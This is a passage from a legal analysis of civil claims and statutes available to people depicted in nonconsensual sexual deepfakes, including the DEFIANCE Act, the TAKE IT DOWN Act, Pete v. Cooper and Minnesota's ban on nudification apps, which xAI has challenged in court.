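A parent who posts the nude out of spite earns nothing from it, so the teacher it depicts would probably lose under either statute. She would have to rely on the common law, and under the *Restatement* the benefit need not be money. The parent could reply that he took no advantage of her standing, because he was trying to destroy it. Her best answer is that other parents looked at the picture only because it showed their children's teacher, so he used her standing to get their attention. A judge could reasonably accept either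 argument. Tennessee removed this difficulty in 2024 by making people liable for publishing someone's likeness when they know that she has not authorised it.

A website that charges for access is plainly using the picture for trade. The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach* describes a suit in which three women allege that a group of men built erotic chatbots from their social media photographs and sold subscriptions to them. Proving a large loss is harder. If a site has 20,000 pictures and 2,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, the teacher's equal share of the revenue is one dollar a month, and she earned no modelling fees that the site could undercut. If users uploaded the pictures, the site may also claim protection under Section 230, which does not protect sites against intellectual property claims. Rothman notes that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a right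 of publicity claim counts as one.

An app that advertises itself with the teacher's "before" and "after" pictures is the easiest to sue, because every version of the appropriation claim covers advertising. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, brought a publicity claim against the company behind the face-swapping app Reface. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that a federal judge in California let the claim proceed in September 2023 and rejected the company's argument that copyright law displaced it.

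But an app that only processes the photograph the parent uploads has not used her face in advertising. She would have to argue that her likeness is part of what the app sells. Tennessee's law also covers tools, but only if their main purpose is to produce the likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual". The operator of a nudify app would say that the law doesn't cover its software because it works on anybody.

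If an anonymous account posts the picture, she cannot prove that the poster benefited because she does not know who he is or why he posted it. She should still be able to unmask the account under *Doe v. Cahill*, because she can swear that the face is hers and that she never consented. Once she knows who the poster is, his messages may show what he gained. Users of the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied traded these images, and a court might count pictures received in exchange as a benefit. If he posted it for no apparent reason, she will have the same difficulty proving a benefit as with the spiteful parent.

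### The suit against EBY

Unlike the teacher, the plaintiff in a recent case has a market price for her image. Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with 400,000 followers, had been a paid brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY since May 2024, according to *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026). She sued the company in federal court in San Francisco on June 9, 2026.

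The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) reports an influencer's allegation that EBY ignored the content she had supplied and posted an AI-altered video in which her breasts showed through a sheer bra. She says the company could post through her Instagram account, so her followers thought the video was hers. Press reports cover only the filing, and no court appears to have ruled on her allegations.

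Tranchin's right of publicity claim fits the facts well. She says EBY used her likeness "in order to sell underwear", and her fees give a jury a starting point for damages. She does not have to say how closely the simulated breasts resemble her own. She has also sued for defamation, but if EBY used that claim to ask intrusive questions, she could drop it and still seek damages for the advertisement.

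Consent may be a harder issue for Tranchin than for the teacher, who never signed anything with the parent. Tranchin agreed to promote EBY and let it post in her name, so EBY may argue that their contract allowed it to edit what she supplied.

### When a magazine says the picture is news

Courts protect publishers who use names and pictures in reports on matters of public interest, since newspapers could hardly operate if everyone they mentioned had to agree. A lingerie advertiser does not have this defence. Because of this privilege, the British novelist Jackie Collins lost a $10 million judgment she had won.

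In May 1980 the magazine *Adelina* printed two photographs from a film that Collins had written, one showing an actress topless and the other showing her in an orgy scene. It identified the actress as Collins, who had not appeared in the film. Collins sued under her married name, Lerman. The trial judge dismissed her libel claim because she had not alleged a specific financial loss, but ruled for her under New York's privacy statute. He required only that the defendants had used her name in the state, for trade, without written consent. She could recover ordinary damages whether or not they knew of the mistake. A jury then awarded her $40 million against the magazine's distributor, and the judge cut it to $10 million.

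The Second Circuit reversed the entire award. Judge Cardamone called the article "vapid", but wrote that it concerned the growing use of nudity in films, and Collins had written a film with nude scenes. She could have overcome the privilege by showing that the photographs had no real connection with the article, but he found that they did. She therefore had to show that the publication was substantially false and that the distributor was at fault. The photographs obviously did not show her, but as a public figure she also had to prove actual malice, and her evidence fell short. A New York court had applied the same rule in 1982 to a boxer whom *High Society* had wrongly named as a topless fighter.

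A plaintiff may therefore still have to prove falsity to answer a defence. Collins could do so without evidence about her body, because another woman was in the film. Even so, the court's opinion records that she "has never appeared nude in public", which she did not need to say to prove the photographs false.

New York has since made even that answer less reliable. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Photographs illustrating newsworthy topic not actionable* (2000) describes the case of Jamie Messenger, a 14-year-old model. The magazine *YM* had printed photographs of her beside a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three men. The state's highest court held that Messenger could not recover, even though readers might have taken her for the girl in the letter. In California, by contrast, a publisher can lose the privilege by using someone's picture in a knowingly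 false way to increase sales. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court allows “Baywatch” actor to take Playgirl case to trial* reports that an appeals court sent Jose Solano's case to a jury over a *Playgirl* cover that he said wrongly suggested there were nude pictures of him inside.

A picture of an ordinary teacher shared in a parents' group is not news. But if a local gossip site ran it under a headline about a school scandal, the site would claim the privilege, and she might have to prove the picture fake after all.

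In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court recognised a related defence for artists whose work adds significant creative elements to a person's likeness, but found that realistic drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts did not qualify. Two years later it protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms. A photorealistic nude is more like the T-shirts, because viewers want it for the likeness. The maker could reply that he invented the whole body, and that argument is stronger the more fantastical the picture is. Rothman thinks that First Amendment protection is weakest when a deepfake is likely to deceive people. On that view, the plaintiff may again have to discuss whether viewers believed the image was real.

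### Rothman and the NO FAKES Act

Rothman is concerned about laws that treat a person's likeness as property that someone else can own or license. She argues that lawmakers should focus on whether the person shown really agreed and whether the public is deceived. In her view, many recent laws neglect both because their drafters were thinking about the entertainment industry's income.

Rothman uses the term "deceptively-authorized" for deepfakes that have legal permission although the person shown never approved them. In the 2025 case *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors alleged that a company had paid for recordings "for research purposes only" and then sold clones of their voices. An aspiring model might similarly sign away all uses of her likeness and later find that the buyer has made a nude image of her. Tennessee's law, which helps against the spiteful parent, also makes rights in a person's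 likeness "freely assignable". Rothman adds that the terms of service of X and Instagram let those companies modify whatever users upload. A judge might well refuse to read such a clause as consent to a nude, but the company could argue that it is.

Licensing has advantages for someone like Tranchin, who earns her living from it and can use her fees to measure her loss. Rothman objects to long, broad licences and to agents who can approve a replica without consulting the person it shows, but not to a person licensing a particular use.

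Rothman found both problems in the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas. Members of Congress introduced a new version on May 20, 2026. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Manatt, reports that the bill would still give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, and that it had not cleared committee. People could still license that right, so much of her criticism probably still applies.

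The bill could still help the teacher. The 2025 version would have made it unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public, and would have set damages of $5,000 to $25,000 for defendants other than online services. If those provisions remain, she would not have to prove that the parent had a commercial purpose or that her face has a market value.

The main change in 2026 is a procedure for contesting removals. Someone whose post an online service has taken down could send a counter-notice with a notarised signature, contact details and consent to be sued in federal court. He would have to state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, for instance because the material "is not a digital replica". The service could restore the post after at least 14 days unless the person shown had sued. If he knowingly sent a false counter-notice, he would owe $25,000 or her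 actual losses, whichever was greater.

This would probably deter the parent, who would have to lie under his own name, and the person behind the anonymous account, who would have to identify himself. It would not deter a reposter who honestly believed the nude was real. The teacher would have 14 days to sue him. Because the bill covers only digital replicas, she would have to show that software had made the picture. Ordinary appropriation does not require this because it covers both genuine and fabricated pictures.

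### Outrageous conduct

Spite weakens the appropriation claim but helps a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The *Restatement* requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that he meant to cause severe emotional distress or recklessly ignored the risk, and that she suffered such distress as a result. Insults and ordinary unkindness are not enough. A jury could easily find it outrageous to circulate a nude picture of a teacher among her pupils' parents, whether the picture was real or fake.

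She also does not need to prove that anyone else saw the image. If the parent had sent the nude only to her, with a note saying that he would enjoy looking at it, he would not have defamed her or publicised anything, but he might still be liable for her emotional distress.

The emotional distress claim is weaker against people who never thought about her, because California courts generally require the defendant to direct his conduct at the plaintiff or act in her presence. The owner of a pornography site with 20,000 pictures could say that he had never heard of her. She can strengthen her claim by writing to him, because if he then keeps the picture up, he knows who she is and how it is harming her.

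Proving severe distress exposes her private life, though not her body. She may have to describe panic attacks or explain why she could not face her class, and the parent can ask what else was going wrong in her life. The Supreme Court held in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) that conversations with a psychotherapist are privileged, but federal judges disagree about whether a patient gives up that protection by suing over emotional distress. The court may also order a psychiatric examination. Someone who returned to work the next morning and hid her distress may struggle to convince a jury that it was severe.

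Texas restricts the claim further. Its Supreme Court ruled in *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Zeltwanger* (2004) that the tort exists only to fill gaps, so a plaintiff cannot use it when another tort covers the core of the complaint. A Texas judge might tell the teacher to sue for defamation, which would make falsity an issue again. Elsewhere a plaintiff can lose on defamation and still win on distress, as the rapper Megan Thee Stallion did, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Defamation Claim Dismissed for Blogger in Megan Thee Stallion Suit* (2025).

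### Public figures after *Hustler v. Falwell*

In 1983 *Hustler* printed a parody of a Campari advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The page carried a small-print warning not to take it seriously. Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and emotional distress. The privacy claim failed because Virginia's statute, like New York's, covers only uses in advertising and trade. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could have understood the parody as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, half of it in punitive damages.

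The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that political cartoonists have always tried to wound their targets, and that jurors could use a standard as subjective as "outrageousness" to punish opinions they disliked. A public figure therefore cannot recover for emotional distress over "publications such as the one here at issue" without also proving that the publication contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

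For a celebrity or a candidate, this removes most of the benefit of the claim. If the maker labels a sexual deepfake as fake, he can argue that it contains no false statement of fact, as in Falwell's case. If he presents it as real, the person shown must prove falsity and actual malice, as in a defamation suit.

Her lawyer's best argument is that Rehnquist's opinion in *Falwell* protected debate about public figures, and a realistic sex video of an actress comments on nothing. The parody in that case, though crude, mocked a preacher's moral authority. The Supreme Court had not faced a video like hers when it decided the case in 1988. A judge who accepted the distinction would still need a way to separate pornography from obscene satire, and Rehnquist did not trust juries to make that sort of judgment.

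The First Amendment can also bar claims by private plaintiffs. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the funeral of a marine, Matthew Snyder, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". His father won millions of dollars for emotional distress but lost the award on appeal because the signs addressed public issues. The Supreme Court noted that the church had no earlier quarrel with him that might suggest it was using those issues to disguise a private attack. The parent who posted the teacher's nude knows her and may resent a grade she gave his child. Evidence of such a grievance would help her answer any claim that he was contributing to a debate about the school.

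## Statutes that ask about consent instead of truth

The teacher objects most to the fact that she never agreed to the picture, but lack of consent alone is not enough for a claim under any of the older torts. Newer statutes base the claim on lack of consent, which she can usually prove by swearing that nobody asked her. To contradict her, the parent would need a message, a contract or a witness, and he has none.

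But a statute also has to define which pictures it covers. Several legislatures cover genuine pictures in one law and fabricated ones in another, so a plaintiff may still have to say which kind hers is and prove it.

### The federal claim from 2022

The 2022 federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 6851, lets a person sue anyone who disclosed an intimate picture of her without her consent, if he knew that she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus her legal fees. Agreeing to pose for a picture does not count as consent to its disclosure, nor does sending it to one person. The statute exempts most commercial pornography and disclosures on matters of public concern.

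It is unsettled whether the statute covers a fabricated nude, and no appeals court appears to have decided the point. The parent would rely on the statute's wording, which protects someone whose "body appears in whole or in part" in the picture. The picture must also show the private parts of an identifiable person, or that person engaged in a sexual act. In the teacher's nude, nothing below the neckline is a real person's body.

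She could answer that her face is part of her body, and that a picture can depict something that never existed. Her better argument comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law on removing intimate images from websites. The Act uses the 2022 definition of an "intimate visual depiction" and defines a digital forgery as one kind of intimate visual depiction. If the 2022 definition covered only genuine pictures, no image could meet the 2025 definition of a digital forgery.

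The parent replies that the Senate has since voted to add fabricated images to section 6851, which would be unnecessary if the section already covered them. But courts usually give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and legislators often amend a law to remove doubt. The teacher's reading of the definitions seems slightly better to me than the parent's, though the phrase about the body doesn't fit it easily.

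On the broad reading, a plaintiff could allege that the picture shows her nude, that the parent disclosed it and that she never consented, without saying whether it is real. On the narrow reading, suing under the statute amounts to publicly stating that the picture is genuine, as suing under the disclosure tort does.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would settle whether federal law covers fabrications. It defines an "intimate digital forgery" as a picture that meets three conditions. The picture must falsely represent an identifiable person, or the conduct or content that makes it intimate. Someone must have made it with software or other technology, which includes altering a genuine picture. And a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must be unable to distinguish it from an authentic picture of the person shown.

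The bill covers people who would not be liable under defamation law. The teacher could sue a parent who made the nude intending to disclose it, possessed it with that intent, disclosed it, or asked for and received it. In each case, the parent must have known that she did not consent or recklessly disregarded that fact. She could also sue someone who made the image without intending to show it to anyone, if that person knew or recklessly disregarded that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

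The bill would let her choose between her actual losses and fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Actual losses would include the defendant's profits, for which she would have to prove only his gross revenue and he would have to prove his expenses. A judge could add punitive damages and order him to delete the picture. She would have ten years to sue, while defamation plaintiffs in many states have one. The ten years would run from when she reasonably discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later.

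The bill treats a picture as a forgery even if a caption, a watermark or its surroundings imply that it is fake, and the U.S. Congress would find that labels do not mitigate the harm. A parent who posted the nude with the words "AI's guess" would probably escape a defamation claim, but he would owe the teacher at least $150,000 under the bill.

The bill is not yet law, having stalled in the House of Representatives since the Senate passed it in January. Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton, whose former boyfriend leaked a real video of her when she was 19, said more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists the bill as still "held at the desk" in early December, meaning the House had not sent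 it to a committee. According to Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before this Congress ends.

### How authenticity comes back

Liability under the bill depends on consent, but also on whether the picture "falsely represents" the plaintiff. That makes falsity an element again, and she has the burden of persuasion on it.

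But the falsity she has to prove is much narrower than in defamation. The picture only has to be false "in whole or in part", and the staff photograph is enough to prove it because it shows that software produced everything below the neckline. Her reputation and the sting of the accusation don't matter. If she once sent a nude to a boyfriend, the parent can't argue that the fake was close enough to the truth, because the question is whether this picture is false. A judge would have little reason to let him ask about the nude.

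The "indistinguishable" test reverses the parties' usual positions. In a defamation case, the parent wants jurors to think the picture might be real. Here he would point to a sixth finger or a melted earring and argue that nobody could be fooled, while the teacher would argue that it looks genuine. She would rely on the picture itself and the reactions of people who saw it, so she still needs witnesses, and the jury probably has to look at the picture. The parent might also argue that it isn't a convincing picture of her because the body lacks a scar or is the wrong shape. She should answer that a reasonable person doesn't know what she looks like undressed. If a judge let him compare the two bodies anyway, the test would bring back the inquiry that a consent-based claim was supposed to avoid.

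A crude fake can fail the test of realism and still do harm. Pupils who pass round a clumsy fake nude of their teacher humiliate her whether or not they believe it is real.

The bill also covers genuine and forged pictures in separate clauses. A plaintiff who cannot tell whether her picture is genuine or forged could therefore lose under both clauses if jurors thought the two possibilities equally likely, as she could with claims for false light and disclosure.

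The bill's wording may let the plaintiff win without proving whether the picture is genuine or forged. It defines a forgery as an "intimate visual depiction" with certain further features, so the clause on disclosing intimate visual depictions arguably covers both kinds of picture, and jurors could find for her whichever they believed it was. But the bill repeatedly pairs "intimate visual depiction" and "forgery" with "or", as if they never overlapped, and this reading would make the separate clause on disclosing forgeries largely redundant. Since both clauses carry the same $150,000, a judge would have a practical reason to prefer the broader reading.

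A similar problem arises when a neighbour forwards the nude believing that it is real and knowing that the teacher never agreed. He would be liable if it were real, but because it is fake, he can argue that he did not "knowingly" disclose a forgery. On the strict reading, neither clause covers him, though his mistake should not excuse him, since he thought he was spreading a stolen private photograph.

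### Florida, New York and Minnesota

State legislatures have written claims specifically for fabricated images, and those claims also depend on the picture being fake.

Florida put its law in the statutory chapter on defamation and libel, but a plaintiff need not show damage to her reputation. The Florida Senate's *Promotion of an altered sexual depiction; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2022) covers a "realistic version" of an identifiable person with someone else's or computer-generated nude body parts, or engaged in sexual conduct that never happened. This includes face swaps, nudification and wholly generated scenes. The defendant must have "willfully and maliciously" promoted the picture without the plaintiff's consent, when he knew or reasonably should have known that it was altered. She can recover $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A disclaimer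 is not a defence, and online services are exempt from liability for what their users post.

The Florida statute covers only realistic pictures, but the plaintiff must also show that the defendant should have realised the picture was altered. The more realistic the fake, the more believable a reposter's claim that he thought it was real becomes. A "deepfake" label, which weakens a defamation claim, helps the plaintiff here, because a defendant who shared the labelled clip can hardly say he thought it was real.

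Florida has since extended the law to people who never publish anything. The Florida Senate's summary of a 2025 bill, *CS/CS/HB 757*, lists the added offenses as wilfully generating an altered sexual depiction without consent, soliciting one, and possessing one with intent to promote it maliciously. The statute's heading, *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (Florida Senate, 2026), no longer includes the word "promotion".

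New York's Civil Rights Law 52-c uses nearly the same three categories, and the picture must depict them "realistically". It differs in requiring that the defendant knew or should have known that she did not consent. If a neighbour took the nude for a real private photograph, that mistake is no defence, and a disclaimer does not protect him either.

New York's rule on consent is unusually strict. Consent counts only if the person shown signed an agreement, written in plain language, that describes the material. A former boyfriend who says the plaintiff laughed and told him to go ahead cannot use that as a defence, so there is no reason to question her about what she said to him or what their relationship was like. The statute protects work of political or newsworthy value, but adds that a picture is not newsworthy merely because it shows a public figure. That provision would not have helped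 the novelist Jackie Collins, because the magazine in her case printed an unaltered picture of an actress under the wrong name.

New York covers genuine pictures in a separate section, 52-b, which requires that the person shown expected the image to remain private when it was taken and that the defendant meant to harass, annoy or alarm her. A plaintiff who is unsure whether her picture is real therefore faces two sets of elements, and evidence that proves one claim may weaken the other.

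Minnesota divides its law in the same way. Its section 604.32 applies to a deepfake that appears to authentically depict conduct in which the person "did not in fact engage". A plaintiff can recover her losses, the defendant's profits and a civil penalty of up to $100,000. She has to show that the defendant knew she had not consented to the deepfake's public dissemination, which is harder to prove than New York's "should have known" standard. The parent could also argue that a picture with a prominent label doesn't appear authentic and so isn't covered.

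### British Columbia's single definition

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, provides a single claim for leaked photographs, nudified ones and entirely generated scenes. It covers a picture in which a person "is or is depicted as" nude, nearly nude or engaged in a sexual act, whether or not the picture has been altered. The applicant can say that the picture shows her nude and that she did not agree to it, and the decision-maker does not need to determine whether the body is hers. She can take the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which works mostly online, or to court.

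The Act requires that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the picture was made and when it was distributed, which fits fabricated pictures badly. The parent might argue that the teacher could expect no privacy because she was fully dressed on a public web page. But the requirement is better read as applying to the intimate picture, and nobody expects strangers to see them naked because a school has published their portrait. The definition expressly includes altered images, and accepting the parent's argument would leave those words with almost no effect.

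| Law | Must she prove that the picture is fabricated? | Must it look real? | Does a "fake" label help the defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 6851 | No, but the statute may cover only genuine pictures | No | Unsettled |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Yes, for the forgery claim | Yes, to a reasonable person | No |
| Florida 836.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York 52-c | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minnesota 604.32 | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
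| British Columbia | No | No | Probably not |

### *Pete v. Cooper*

A jury has applied the Florida statute in a case brought by Megan Pete, the rapper Megan Thee Stallion. Pete testified in 2022 that the singer Tory Lanez, whose legal name is Daystar Peterson, had shot at her feet, and the jury at that trial convicted him. Milagro Cooper, an online commentator known as Milagro Gramz, then spent months attacking Pete's account of the shooting on social media, where Cooper had more than 100,000 followers.

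On June 8, 2024, Cooper liked a post on X containing a deepfake pornographic video of Pete and told her followers to look at her likes, where the video was visible. Pete sued that October in federal court in Miami. She did not accuse Cooper of making the video, and her complaint said its author was unknown, according to Rolling Stone India's *Megan Thee Stallion Gives Emotional Testimony About Deepfake Porn Video*.

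Cooper argued that liking a post is not "promoting" it. In a February 2025 order in *Pete v. Cooper*, reproduced on FindLaw, Chief Judge Cecilia Altonaga let the claim proceed. The statute defines "promote" to include exhibiting and presenting. Cooper's page of likes had displayed the video, and she had allegedly brought it to public attention by sending people to that page.

The same order shows that Pete had to do little at that stage to establish that the video was fake. Neither side disputed that it was an altered sexual depiction, so they argued only about what Cooper had done with it. At the trial in November 2025, Pete testified, "I know it's not me". Cooper had good reason not to insist that the video was genuine, because that would have meant saying she had sent her followers to a real recording of Pete having sex.

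Pete still had to reveal a good deal about herself. She told the court that it was "really embarrassing" that other people had to watch the video, Rolling Stone India reported. To prove emotional distress, she described wanting to die. CBS News' *Jurors rule in favor of Megan Thee Stallion* reports that she also testified to a four-week therapy programme costing $240,000 and to losing at least four contracts worth about $1 million each. Almost all of this testimony concerned what the video and the rest of the campaign had done to her, rather than whether the body was hers.

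The jury returned its verdict on December 1, 2025. The *Verdict Form* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) contains 16 questions, and *Megan Thee Stallion Wins $75K in Defamation/Emotional Distress/Altered Sexual Depiction Case* (The Volokh Conspiracy) gives the amounts awarded.

| Claim | What the jurors found | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Cooper accused Pete of perjury, and this caused actual damage | $15,000, plus $1,000 punitive |
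| Emotional distress | Cooper's conduct was extreme and outrageous, and Pete's distress was severe | $8,000, plus $1,000 punitive |
| Altered sexual depiction | Cooper willfully and maliciously promoted it without consent, and knew or should have known that it was altered | $50,000 |

The defamation question concerned three remarks suggesting that Pete had lied under oath, such as "Was Megan Thee Stallion caught trying to deceive the courts again?" Her complaint had also attacked statements that she was an alcoholic and mentally incompetent. The defamation question did not mention the video, although headlines described a defamation victory over a deepfake. The case therefore offers no guidance on whether a fabricated sexual video is defamatory, or on who would have to prove it false. Two-thirds of the money came from the claim under the statute.

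The defamation award was removed and later restored. Florida requires a plaintiff to send a media defendant written notice at least five days before suing for libel or slander. At the start of the case, Altonaga had decided, taking Pete's allegations as true, that Cooper was not a media defendant. The jurors answered six questions on the same issue. They found that her commentary was neither neutral nor impartial, but that she regularly published information, did so to inform the public, and worked much like traditional news media. On balance, they classed her as media. Pete had sent no notice, so the judge removed the defamation award, reducing the total from $75,000 to $59,000.

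On May 29, 2026, Altonaga reversed Pete's loss on defamation. HipHop-N-More's *Judge Concludes Tory Lanez Paid Blogger* (2026) quotes her reasoning that the Petersons had "commissioned" Cooper to publish the three statements, so Cooper was not entitled to notice of a suit over them. The notice rule never affected the $50,000, because it applies only to libel and slander. A private person suing without an expensive law firm could easily miss such a rule, which is a modest practical reason to include the statutory claim.

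Under the statute, Cooper must also pay Pete's legal fees on the deepfake claim, according to Complex's *Megan Thee Stallion Gets Defamation Verdict Against Milagro Cooper Reinstated* (2026), so the case will cost her more than the award. In April the judge refused Pete's request for a permanent injunction that would have restricted Cooper's future statements.

Cooper, who represents herself, has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In June she asked Altonaga to pause collection, saying that she supports two children on an irregular income and cannot afford a bond, according to Complex's *Milagro Gramz Asks Federal Judge to Pause $75,000 Megan Thee Stallion Judgment*. On September 11 the judge let Pete register the judgment in Texas, where Cooper lives, while the challenge continues, according to the entertainment site Baller Alert's *Megan Thee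 Stallion Can Enforce $75K Milagro Gramz Judgment in Texas*. Registration lets Pete pursue Cooper's accounts there but does not itself transfer any money.

*Pete v. Cooper* was easier than the teacher's case would be against a determined opponent. Cooper did not dispute that the video was fake, and Pete was famous enough that nobody needed convincing that people would fabricate such a video of her. If a defendant swore that the nude was real, an unknown plaintiff would have to prove that it was altered, because the Florida statute puts that burden on her.

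### Asking a platform to remove the picture

A lawsuit takes months or years. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, gives the person shown a faster remedy that involves no court. It requires online platforms to remove intimate pictures published without consent when the person shown requests it, whether the pictures are authentic or forged. The Act also makes it a crime to publish certain intimate pictures without consent, but it has separate offences for authentic pictures and digital forgeries, so a prosecutor has to decide which kind a picture is.

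The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It does not cover email or internet access providers. Platforms had one year to set up a procedure and explain it in plain language, and the duty took effect on May 19, 2026.

Suppose the parent posted the nude in a group on a large social network. The teacher, or someone she authorises, sends the network a written request with four things in it:

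1. Her physical or electronic signature.
2. Enough information to find the picture, such as a link.
3. A brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture was published without her consent, with any information that would help the platform confirm this.
4. Her contact details.

The woman making the request does not have to say that the picture is fake. A woman whose genuine photograph had leaked would send the same form, so the request does not reveal whether the body in the picture is hers. The request also never enters a public file.

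The network has to remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or recoloured version may not count as identical, so she would have to send another request for each one she finds. If the parent emailed the nude to three colleagues, the procedure doesn't cover those copies. As with any report, she should save the post before sending a request.

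If the network ignores her, the Act gives her no right to sue it. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. It can treat a failure to comply as a violation of its rules and seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each one. With limited staff, the agency will look for patterns of refusal, so one teacher's complaint may get no response. Her best course is probably still to complain, because her complaint could help the agency establish a pattern.

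The simple removal process that helps the person shown under the TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes false requests easier. Requests are not made under penalty of perjury, and the Act sets no penalty for false ones. It gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object, and it protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith from liability even if the publication turns out to be lawful. By contrast, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, someone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes can owe damages, and the poster can send a counter-notice to have it restored.

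These rules give platforms an incentive to remove posts even when a request is probably invalid. Suppose, with invented odds, that a moderator thinks a request has a 1 in 100 chance of being valid, and that the commission would impose a $50,000 penalty for every wrongful refusal. Keeping the post up has an expected cost of $500, far more than an ordinary post earns in advertising, while removing it costs almost nothing. In practice the commission will miss most wrongful refusals, which weakens the incentive but still leaves it in favor of removal.

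The likely victims of false requests include adult performers whose rivals or stalkers claim to be them, and journalists who publish a picture that embarrasses somebody powerful. The criminal part of the Act exempts matters of public concern, but the removal part does not. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. A political cartoon would not qualify as an intimate visual depiction, but a moderator with a queue of requests and a 48-hour deadline may not look closely.

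A penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce the abuse, but an honest victim may not send the form if she fears being accused of lying. She has to state only a good-faith belief that she did not consent, so a penalty limited to deliberate lies should rarely threaten her. A poster could still use the penalty to harass her, by claiming that she had once agreed and demanding that she defend herself in court.

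### Banning the software

Removal laws apply after someone has posted an image, but Minnesota has also banned the tools used to make one. House File 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, targets technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to an image of a person when the original did not show one. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws.

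Enforcing a ban of this kind requires nothing from the people shown. The attorney general could presumably prove a violation by running the software on a test photograph, without involving a victim or revealing her name or anything about her body. But a victim would have to sue under another law to get compensation, and the ban can't stop someone who runs a freely downloaded model on his own computer.

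xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced many such pictures, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026. Two days later it asked for an emergency order to keep the state from enforcing the law. A federal judge refused on July 31, as Moon (2026), in *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*, reported. The judge noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, and that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

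On September 4 the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the case ended. Minnesota can therefore fine companies while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the finding that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state". According to AI Challenge Watch, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the law. xAI appealed the same day. The state has separately asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI has no standing to sue and that the law is constitutional.

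The constitutional dispute over such bans is still open after the September ruling. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026), xAI says that Minnesota's law restricts constitutionally protected speech, while the state says that it is narrowly tailored to curb the spread of nonconsensual sexual imagery.

xAI makes two legal arguments. One is that the law is a content-based restriction, because it applies or not depending on what a picture shows. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The other is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful kind. A company arguing overbreadth would look for innocent uses, such as an adult who alters a photograph of herself or an artist working with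 a model who has agreed. It could add that a ban on tools stops pictures before anyone has shown them to anybody, while a law against distribution waits for the harm.

Precedent partly supports both sides. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because no real child was involved in making them. That reasoning helps xAI. But the Court did not rule on innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, and it remarked that these are closer to the images the state may ban because they affect real children. A nudified photograph of an adult also shows a real person, though the interest in protecting children is stronger.

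Minnesota's best precedent is *State v. Casillas* (2020). The state's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a criminal law against distributing private sexual images without consent. It relied on the harm to the people shown and on limits that kept the law narrow, including a requirement that the defendant knew or had reason to know of the lack of consent. xAI can fairly argue that a law against software lacks such limits, since the company does not know what each user will do. Minnesota can answer that software that puts realistic genitals on a photograph of a clothed stranger has few uses anybody would defend.

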